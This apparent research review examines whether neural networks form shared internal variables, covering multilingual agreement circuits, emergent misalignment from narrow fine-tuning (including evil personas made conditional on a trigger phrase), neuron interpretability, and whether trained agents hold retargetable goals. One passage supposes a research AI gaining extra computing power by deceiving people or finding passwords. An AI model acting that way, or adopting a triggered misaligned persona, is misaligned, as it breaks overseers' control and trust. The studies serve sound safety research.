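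Languages are easier to compare cleanly than reasoning tasks because many languages can share the same operation while using different words. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied how models make present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. English marks this agreement only in the third person singular ("I speak", "she speaks"), 24 of the other languages mark it more widely, and four do not mark it in the cases tested.

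The researchers gave a model a verb and a pronoun and had it complete the verb, once with the pronoun "I" and once with "she". In the "I" run, they replaced one attention head's output with its output from the "she" run and measured how far this moved the model towards "speaks". They repeated this for every head to map which heads matter in each language.

Within a given model, the maps for languages with verb endings resembled one another, even when the languages were not closely related. They were much less similar to the maps for languages without such endings. The maps for English were closer to those of the first group when the subject was in the third person singular, which is when English verbs need an ending. What a model shares between two languages therefore seems to depend on the operation a sentence requires as well as on the languages themselves.

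Gidi and colleagues also compared what the heads do. Of the 20 most important heads in each language, those shared by two languages divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in very similar ways (average similarity about 0.93). This is good evidence of function reuse, where the same heads move the same kind of information in both languages. However, the researchers studied only attention heads, and only on artificial prompts that the models completed correctly. They swapped activations only within a language, so they did not test whether a "third person singular" signal from a Spanish prompt would change the ending of a French verb.

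Other studies look for shared *features*. These are directions in a model's activations, found by a second network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few such directions. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that very different languages shared up to 50 per cent of their features for the same grammatical concept, while different concepts shared an average of 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features. Classifiers trained to recognize the concepts relied heavily on the multilingual features, but these classifiers are probes, so this does not establish that the language model also relies on those features.

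Sharing also varies by layer. In a model with 1 billion parameters, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features common to 9 to 15 languages mainly in the early and middle layers. Features for a single language, or for two to eight, were mainly in the middle and late layers. Late specialization makes sense because the model has to produce words in one language, and Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small network with separate outputs. The evidence on early layers is less clear, since *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites earlier work that found language-specific neurons concentrated in the earliest and latest layers.

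*What, Where, and How* extends the comparison to programming languages. The ranking of what programming languages share was consistent across its models, but the total amount of sharing differed. The similarity of two tasks may therefore influence which computations a model shares most, while something about the individual model determines how much it shares overall.

### Whether larger models share more or less

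If limited capacity drives sharing, small models should share more than large ones, because they have too few parameters to store a separate copy of each concept for every language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) starts from this idea and follows models through pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. As training went on, more neurons represented the same concept in several languages. Limited capacity could cause this, but so could the faster learning of shared pathways that Saxe and colleagues describe. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing models of different capacity.

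The best support for the prediction comes from *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), which measures how strongly a model's intermediate layers favour words in the question's language compared with English words. Smaller models, including Gemma with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, tended to work in a common space close to English, while larger ones tended to use a separate region of activation space for each language. When models left the common space, their answers became less accurate and less consistent between languages, though the loss of accuracy was smaller in larger models.

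Other measurements do not show this trend. Gidi and colleagues found no single relationship between model size and the similarity of agreement circuits, and Han and colleagues' six models do not show one either.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 13.9% | 2.3% |
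| Llama-3.1 | 70 | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 14.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-Large | 123 | 12.5% | 2.9% |

In both the Mistral and Qwen families, the larger of the two models had more overlap within domains, contrary to the capacity argument. But the increases, 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, are about the same as the difference between the two models with 32 billion parameters. Overlap across domains fell slightly in one family and rose in the other.

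These studies do not show that sharing consistently grows or shrinks with model size, perhaps because size changes both sides of the break-even rule. A larger model has more room for copies, but it can usually also do more tasks, so each quantity has more potential uses. Limited capacity does not guarantee sharing, since some of Johnston and colleagues' smallest models memorized answers instead.

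Sharing is also hard to measure consistently across model sizes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A list of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons may therefore capture a different part of the computation in a large model than in a small one.

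### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning is another way to look for shared variables. If many behaviours depend on one variable, training that changes it to alter one behaviour should alter the others too. This may explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

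A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice can learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about money, or a general one, giving bad advice about everything. Both fit the data equally well, since every example is about money. But the model may already have a variable for the kind of person who is writing, because in pretraining it had to predict text by careful experts as well as by liars and villains. The general solution then only requires changing that variable, while the narrow one also requires making the change depend on the topic.

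The effect requires only a small change to the model, which fits this explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it occurs even when fine-tuning can add only a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter adds one fixed direction to a layer's output, scaled by one weighted sum of the layer's inputs. It has little room for separate rules about code, medicine and money, so most of the effect's breadth must come from how the rest of the model responds to that direction.

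*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared the general and narrow solutions. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model achieves a low training loss, and stable if the loss stays low when the change is slightly disturbed. The norm argument for sharing predicts this greater efficiency when a model already has a widely used feature that fits the new data.

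Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on other questions. They found no substantial differences, and the apparent ones shrank as they added test questions. In most comparisons, the model that fit the financial data better behaved worse on other questions. This shows that training does not easily find a narrow solution by chance, but one may still exist, since nothing in these runs rewarded good behavior on other topics.

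They also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some as well. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, which can overwrite a model's earlier safety training, rather than from a variable that represents bad conduct.

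### Character as the shared variable

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that the variable is character, a stable disposition that affects how a model responds to any input. They took questions about health, careers and car maintenance and had another model answer them in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic (flattering and servile) or hallucinating (confidently inventing facts). They fine-tuned two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the answers from one domain at a time. For comparison, they fine-tuned others on advice that was merely incorrect.

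The models trained on evil answers showed much more misalignment on other questions than those trained on incorrect advice, which showed almost none. The incorrect advice lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, but the evil answers barely affected them. All three characters carried over to domains left out of training, though the evil one did so more weakly than the others.

These results suggest that a model can learn a disposition separately from false beliefs. They are weaker evidence that the disposition already existed as a single variable, because the training data contained thousands of evil answers that openly displayed the character. Incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, whereas bad medical advice was enough to produce it in earlier studies. Su and colleagues' strict definition of misalignment, which required clear intent to harm or the promotion of illegal or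 unethical acts, may explain part of the difference.

They also made the character conditional on a trigger phrase by training models on 500 evil answers to questions that began with the phrase and 500 ordinary answers to questions without it. The models then showed the character almost only when the trigger was present. This is consistent with the trigger setting a variable that many answers depend on, but the models could also have learned a separate way of responding to triggered questions.

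Su and colleagues examined the models' activations using a *persona vector*, a direction associated with a character. The further an answer's activations lay along the direction for an evil character, the more evil the answer was. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It meets the first test for a variable, because the character can be read from the activations, but not the other two.

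Wang and colleagues (2025) found features for misaligned characters that could be used to steer a model's behavior. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for misalignment from models trained on different kinds of bad advice. These directions were very similar, and changing the activations along them could increase or reduce misalignment.

### How general the change is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, much like any other learned behaviour. They dispute that one general direction or an evil persona explains the effect. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average for the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were.

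Prompts closer to the training data produced more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. This correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, so the answer to any single prompt is harder to predict than the figure suggests.

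The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues kept the content the same but rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. They suggest that advice has a stronger effect because it looks more like the test questions.

Different fine-tuned versions of the same model can have similar or nearly orthogonal directions for misalignment. In the OLMo model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction from the activations reduced this to 1.30 per cent, while removing the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28 per cent.

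Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with instructing a model to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 with the instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the whole model to an evil persona. However, the results differed greatly between models, and in OLMo the two correlations were almost the same (−0.65 and −0.66).

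The effect of distance is compatible with a shared variable. Fine-tuning may teach a model to change the variable mainly for prompts that resemble the training data, whereas an instruction may change it for every prompt. Whenever the variable changed, all the computations that use it would still change together. The results on directions are harder to reconcile with a single variable for misalignment. They fit better with one variable that several kinds of advice affect and a separate mechanism for insecure code, although the reversal comes from one model and one pair of datasets.

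The measurements also limit what these studies can establish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that estimates of misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or thresholds, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In November 2026 it still described the reason for the broad effect as contested. There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning can change a quantity the model uses widely, but not that this quantity is a single general character.

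### What individual neurons carry

Until recently, many researchers would have expected neurons to be little help in finding shared variables, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore turned to directions and features, which they need additional tools to extract.

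*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to summarise briefly. In its test, keeping only the 320 most active neurons out of 4,096 for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

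Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to a model's activations as well as what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. For example, one neuron fired for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it added the name "John".

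These findings make it more likely that a model uses a neuron for the same purpose in two tasks that depend on it, so the overlap that Han and colleagues found is somewhat better evidence of shared quantities. This inference has limits, however. The "John" neuron helps produce a name that two facts have in common, but the model does not have to treat the saint and the program as the same thing.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make results easier to share. But in two-hop experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an ordinary transformer represented the same entity very differently in its early and middle layers. So a model may not use a common format for everything it computes, even if the outputs of its individual neurons have one.

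Two neurons that each have one clear function may still be duplicates, because they may have the same function. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Some may be redundant copies, while others may each carry part of the fact. Researchers would have to change them separately and together to find out.

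Researchers can also study fine-tuning by comparing each neuron before and after it. Shone and Dunlap did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) for several kinds of fine-tuned model, including emergently misaligned ones, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This supports the idea that narrow training can have broad effects by changing how a model uses its existing parts. The same comparison could help resolve the dispute over character. If training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code change how models use the same neurons, and editing those neurons changes both models' behavior in the same way, the two kinds of training probably act on a common variable.

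## The argument that goals become internal variables for the same reasons

An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions and observes what follows. A *goal variable* is an internal variable that specifies the outcome an agent is pursuing and that the agent uses to choose its actions. *Retargeting* is changing this variable so that the agent competently pursues a different outcome.

A system can reliably bring about an outcome without a goal variable. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a way to do so, though the cap itself does no searching. They call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They then ask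 when training would produce an optimizer, and their answer uses several of the costs that affect whether a network forms reusable variables for other quantities.

### When training favours search

Training can tune a network's response to each situation directly, or it can build a network that works out a response when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model that measures effort in bits. One bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to make the network capable of x bits of search in any situation, and divides the rest among N situations that each need a different policy. Each situation then receives

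(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while putting all of P into search gives each one 50. With 100 situations, tuning gives each one 10 bits, and search still gives 50. Search gives more bits per situation once there are more than 20 situations. The model leaves out simple habits that work in several situations, so in practice the switch would probably come later.

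Their second argument concerns description length. Suppose a network has to solve one very long maze. A list of all the turns might take 20,000 bits, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze might take 5,000 (both numbers are invented). If training favours short descriptions, it could produce the general procedure even though the training data contain only one maze.

Other conditions make search less likely. Training on a narrow task may not produce search, because simple rules can be enough, as they are for playing noughts and crosses perfectly. Searching also takes time whenever the network runs, so a penalty on running time favours responses worked out during training. Training may never reach a search procedure if a partly formed one does not improve performance. Memory makes search more likely, because a network that can save intermediate results can compute for longer.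 Training a network to predict people may also make search more likely, since the network could reuse its machinery for working out how people pursue their goals. These considerations are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues did not test them.

The maze solver's objective in this argument is always to reach the exit, so the network does not need to store it in a separate place where a researcher could replace it.

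### A search that takes its goal as an input

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that training will tend to produce a search whose goal can be changed. Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a process can call itself on parts of a problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a path-finder can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with a different destination. A procedure that accepted only Seattle as a destination could not do this. So even if an agent's final goal never changes, its subgoals do, and it has to store the current one where the search can read it.

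Commenters on Wentworth's earlier essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), objected that search is slow compared with heuristics (rules of thumb that narrow down the options). One argued that if a network only ever pursues one goal, training will fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search procedure could be used for any goal, but its heuristics estimate the chance of winning and would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

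Wentworth answers that good heuristics often depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. If a path-finder ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route to any target is a straight line, and the length of that line can guide the search through the real maze. This heuristic works for every target because it takes the target as an input. Stockfish's heuristics do not take a goal as an input, but Stockfish has only ever had one goal, which is to win. Both examples fit the view that the range of goals an agent faces determines whether its heuristics are general.

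That range grows quickly when goals combine. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that can collect either a small blue cheese or a small pink cheese on its way to a large one. To collect all three, it cannot average the two paths, because the average might lead straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a path. With ten small cheeses, there are 1,024 combinations, and storing a separate behaviour for each would take a lot of memory.

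### Counting what an agent has to store

An invented example shows how the number of goals affects storage. Suppose an agent acts in a world with 10,000 states and can take four actions in each. It could store a separate 10,000-entry table for each goal, listing the best action in each state. Alternatively, it could store a *transition model* that all goals share, with 40,000 entries giving the next state for each state and action. Suppose the planner that uses this model takes another 20,000 entries, and each goal takes one entry.

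| Number of goals | Entries with separate tables | Entries with a shared model and planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 60,001 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 60,006 |
| 7 | 70,000 | 60,007 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 60,100 |

Seven is the smallest number of goals for which sharing a model and planner is more efficient than not sharing them. This is the same break-even rule as before, applied to a model and planner used for several goals.

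The threshold depends on how we measure storage. Naming one of four actions takes 2 bits, while naming one of 10,000 states takes about 13.3. If every entry in the shared design takes 13.3 bits, that design first uses less storage at 40 goals. The threshold is lower in a regular world. For example, on a grid where each move either succeeds or hits a wall, storing a transition takes only one bit, and the threshold falls to 16 goals, assuming the action tables do not also become more compact.

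Tables are faster to run than a planner. A table supplies an action in one lookup, whereas a planner that checks every transition once needs 40,000 lookups to find a route. If the route has 100 steps and the agent remembers it, that averages 400 lookups per step. Suppose that saving one lookup per step is worth as much as saving 1,000 entries of storage. Sharing one planner across goals then beats the tables only once there are 46 goals, or 4,007 if the agent has to plan afresh at every step. Depth is a further obstacle for the planner. A simple search extends its routes one step at a time, so finding a 100-step route takes 100 rounds in sequence, which a network with 30 layers cannot do in one pass.

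These totals determine whether the goals share a planner, but an agent with separate tables may have a goal variable too. An agent with 100 tables must record which one to use, and changing that record would make it pursue another of its 100 goals. If a researcher inserts a goal that the agent never had in training, a shared planner can find a route to the new target, but an agent with separate tables has no table for it.

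Mathematical results support the claim that capable agents have the information in a transition model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate transition probabilities from an agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice reveals which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and enough choices reveal the probabilities. For a transition with probability one half, the choices of an agent that performs perfectly on goals with up to 51 subgoals give the probability to within 0.1. With 5,001 subgoals, they give it to within 0.01. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and requires competence at fewer goals.

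But the theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside. An enormous collection of separate tables would also satisfy it, because a researcher could work out the transition probabilities by comparing the tables. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

### Fixed, varying and visible goals

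Whether an agent needs to hold its goal in its activations depends on whether the goal varies during training. If the goal never varies, training can build it into the weights. The agent's search or habits then lead to the goal without any activation that distinguishes it from other outcomes. In the comments on Wentworth's earlier essay, one reader asked why training would leave the goal replaceable if it could hard-code it. Wentworth answered that the search has to call itself on subproblems. This is a reason to expect variables for subgoals, but the final goal could still be in the weights.

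A fixed goal can also be ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would behave the same way until it met a blue door. Varying the goal in training could help, just as extra tasks can force other networks to draw finer distinctions.

If the goal varies but is visible to the agent at every step, the agent can reread it each time. A language model can often do this because its instructions stay in the text it is processing. Working out the goal once and storing the result may still save computation if the instruction is hard to interpret and many later computations depend on the goal.

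The case for holding a goal in activations is strongest when the goal varies and the agent has to remember it. Suppose an agent passes one of two signs telling it which way to turn at a fork, but cannot see the sign from the fork. The correct turn leads to a reward 90 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 10 per cent. If the agent's memory is the same whichever sign it saw, it must behave the same way at the fork, so it will get the reward only half the time when the two signs are equally common.

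Nayebi (2026) proves a general version in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. If an agent's memory merges histories that call for opposite choices, the agent must perform worse than the best possible, by an amount that depends on how often this happens and how much the choices matter. In the example, the theorem gives a minimum loss of 44 per cent, which is exactly the drop from 90 to 50 per cent as a share of 90. The theorem concerns predictions about what the agent will observe, but it covers this case if the reward is one of those observations.

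The theorem requires the agent to remember something that distinguishes the two signs, but this need not be a goal. An agent that faces only one fork could remember "turn left". A goal becomes the more compact thing to remember when many later decisions depend on it, especially if the agent cannot know in advance which decisions it will face. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to keep only one copy of what it remembers. Nayebi points out that no result of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

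### The case against a goal slot

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) propose that training produces many heuristics, each active in particular contexts, and that a goal is a description people apply to the resulting behaviour. They reject the idea that a trained agent will have a "goal slot" whose contents someone could swap while the rest of the agent kept working. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had used the term for an assumption in some arguments that AI systems might secretly pursue goals of their own.

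One of their reasons is the computation required, for which they cite *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023). Millidge considers an agent with a separate world model, planner and reward function, any of which could be replaced without affecting the others. Such an agent has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case a later goal needs it, and it cannot take shortcuts that work for only one goal. Most trained agents avoid much of this overhead by doing the planning work during training, so the finished network goes directly from a situation to an action. The storage count is consistent with Millidge's argument when there are few goals, since with one goal the shared design needs six times as many entries as the table.

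Millidge treats full separation as one end of a trade-off, and different agents fall at different points along it. The point about computational cost is therefore compatible with a goal variable in an agent that has many goals. In a version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Millidge also distinguishes between being able to build an agent with any goal and building an agent that can switch goals while it operates. The argument about computational cost applies only to building agents that can switch goals.

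Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for a task is generally better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. This compares ways of building a network, so we can infer little from it about what forms inside a network trained as a whole. The evidence is also mixed, since built-in shared modules helped Patil and colleagues' networks.

Belrose and Pope's other main argument is that even if a system had an inner objective, that objective might not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest score. It would be misleading to say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits, because its choices also depend on which plans the language model proposes. If the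 system considered many more plans, it would eventually find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They do not expect it to find clever ways of preventing lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the classifier never learned to give such plans low scores.

This example is a good reason not to predict an agent's behaviour from its objective alone. But the classifier's score is an internal variable that determines which plan the system chooses, and replacing the classifier would change those choices. It is less clear that this would retarget the system, since the language model might never propose a competent plan for the new objective. The argument is therefore better evidence of limits on what a researcher could achieve by changing a goal variable than evidence that no such variable exists.

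### Search as compression

The counting argument, in its original form, is that many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training, so training will probably produce a wrong one. In their essay, Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems, although an astronomical number of functions fit those problems and give wrong answers on others. In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and Wentworth defend a corrected form of the argument.

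The corrected argument gives more weight to simpler solutions. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth reasons that a solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it. Suppose a network has 100 parameters that can each be 0 or 1. A solution that fixes 60 of them has 2⁴⁰ possible settings, while one that fixes 70 has 2³⁰, about a thousandth as many. If training is more likely to find solutions with more settings, it will favour compact ones. When an agent faces varied problems, a general search may be more compact than a separate solution for each. General-purpose search would then appear for the same reason that networks generalize.

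This reply explains how a goal slot could arise without anyone designing it, but no one has shown that search is the compact solution in a real network, where depth is limited and a search may need many layers. Training also doesn't choose settings at random, and it can miss a more compact solution, as it did in some of Johnston and colleagues' small models.

Another comment on the essay distinguishes a bias towards short programs from a bias towards fast ones. Much of the dispute depends on which bias more closely resembles real training. If storage matters most, the shared planner is favoured after a few goals, but a heavy penalty on running time can delay this until there are thousands of goals.

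A comment on the March 2026 post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* gives another reason to expect specialized solutions. Evolution selects mutations by their effect over a whole lifetime, so each use of a general ability can add to its advantage. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve performance on individual examples, which may favour local fixes. But gradient descent also adds up the adjustments across all examples, which is why shared pathways learned faster in Saxe and colleagues' networks. Another reader replied that evolution mostly produces rather narrow intelligence.

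### Goals that are active only in some contexts

An agent could also plan towards goals in some situations and rely on habits in others. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished written dialogue, describes a range of algorithms, from replaying a memorized sequence of actions to planning every action from the desired outcome. One participant argues that a single system could use different algorithms from this range for different activities. For example, it might search ahead when it plays chess but repeat familiar jokes without considering their effect. It could also know a lot about a subject without using that knowledge in its plans.

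The storage example shows why a mixture might be most efficient. An agent with a shared planner could add a 10,000-entry table for a goal it pursues every day, to save hundreds of lookups per step, and use the planner for rare goals. Its goal variable would then affect its behaviour only when it was planning. Wentworth similarly observes that people can take on almost any task but spend most of their time acting from habit.

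The other participant in the dialogue doubts that planning would stay within such limits in a very capable agent. Research repeatedly requires noticing missing knowledge, finding it and using it in a plan. An agent that has practised this in thousands of contexts has probably learned it well enough to apply it in most others. This participant also claims that context-dependent goals are unstable once an agent reflects on them. The first participant replies that ability may grow mainly through better memorized habits, which together produce goal-directed behaviour without more internal search.

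The test case is an AI system that can complete a six-month research project and needs more computing power. The two participants ask whether it would look for processors on other servers and try to get access by asking people, deceiving them or finding passwords. One thinks it might never consider this if its training data did not include such strategies. The other argues that a genuinely new research project involves bigger departures from the training data than getting this access would.

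### What an experiment could check

The two sides make different predictions about agents that have learned to pursue several goals.

| Test | If the goals share a planner | If each goal has its own heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Insert another goal from training | The agent pursues it | The agent may also pursue it, by switching heuristics |
| Insert a goal that was not in training | The agent pursues it competently | The agent fails or acts inconsistently |
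| Block a route and let the agent learn this while pursuing one goal | It avoids the route for its other goals too | It has to relearn the route for each goal |
| Train on more goals in the same world | Storage needs grow slowly | Storage needs grow in proportion to the number of goals |

The first test is the only one that doesn't distinguish the two designs, so an agent's success at switching between familiar goals is weak evidence for general-purpose search. Abel and Ho describe a related test that psychologists use on animals. After a rat has learned where to find water in a maze, the experimenters move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal rather than following a habit.

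Researchers could compare fixed, visible and remembered goals by training three otherwise identical agents in the same maze. The first would always have the same target, the second would see a sign showing the target at every step, and the third would see the sign only at the start. Copying the activations that might hold the target from one run into another should redirect the third agent. The same change should have no comparable effect on the first agent, and the second should recover as soon as it reads the sign again. Penalizing running time or removing layers should make all three agents rely more on heuristics that work only for the goals in their training.

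Researchers could use a harmless version of the computing-power case to test how far an agent's planning generalizes. They could teach the agent to use a tool in one setting and to pursue a goal in another, then make the goal reachable only with the tool. If the agent uses the tool without further training, its planning draws on knowledge from outside the context where it learned the goal.

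## Looking inside trained agents for a goal variable

Researchers have looked for goals inside several trained agents. To compare their results, we can ask whether the goal varied during training, whether the agent could read it from its observations at every step, what the researchers found inside the network, and whether changing what they found redirected the agent. The first two questions matter because an agent has little need to store a goal that is fixed or always in view.

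### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that walks through mazes to a piece of cheese. Another team had trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights so that the network earns more reward. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a picture of the maze at each step. In training, the cheese's location varied within a 5-by-5 area at the top right, and the agent could always see it.

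When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separate at a fork, always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent. Even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line.

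About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with a little other information.

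Mini and colleagues then removed the cheese and edited the channels by hand to point to a chosen square. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities of the correct actions along the path to that square and calculated their geometric mean. Averaged over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they set a single activation in one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. (The score is not a success rate. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.65 would complete a 20-step path without a mistake about once in 5,500 attempts, although it could also arrive after correcting its mistakes.)

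The researchers conclude that pathways outside the 11 channels also help the network find cheese. That is likely, but the edits were also crude. One cell of a channel covers more than one square of the maze, and real cheese produces a more natural pattern of activations than a single high value. The single-channel edit used a value of 5.5, while the 11-channel edit used 1 in each channel, so the small gain from 0.647 to 0.695 does not measure how much each extra channel contributes. A cleaner test would copy all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the chosen square and check whether this still worked less well than moving the cheese.

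The 11 channels are probably redundant copies that later layers combine, rather than private copies that each control a separate piece of behaviour. Editing one channel worked nearly as well as editing all 11, whereas editing a private copy should have had little effect on the rest of the behaviour. The break-even rule may explain why training left so many copies. Spotting cheese in a picture takes little computation, so the network would save little by doing it only once.

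It is less clear that the channels hold a goal. They show where the cheese is, and editing them has an effect similar to moving the cheese in the picture. The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, and the agent often acted as if the cheese were not there. Adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to head for the cheese, unless that variable was already at its maximum.

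Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", though the retargeting was only partial. Redirecting the agent to a square was harder the further that square was from the route to the top-right corner. This makes sense if training built a fixed pull towards that area into the weights, since editing the cheese channels would not remove it.

A later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examines whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar places. It covers more than 100 ways of training and tests each agent in over 250 environments. The tests measure behaviour, so they cannot show whether any agent has a goal variable.

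### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies have examined agents with the same design, trained on puzzles with four boxes in an 8-by-8 area. The agents gained 10 points for finishing and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 per step. Their goal never varied, and they could see the targets at every step.

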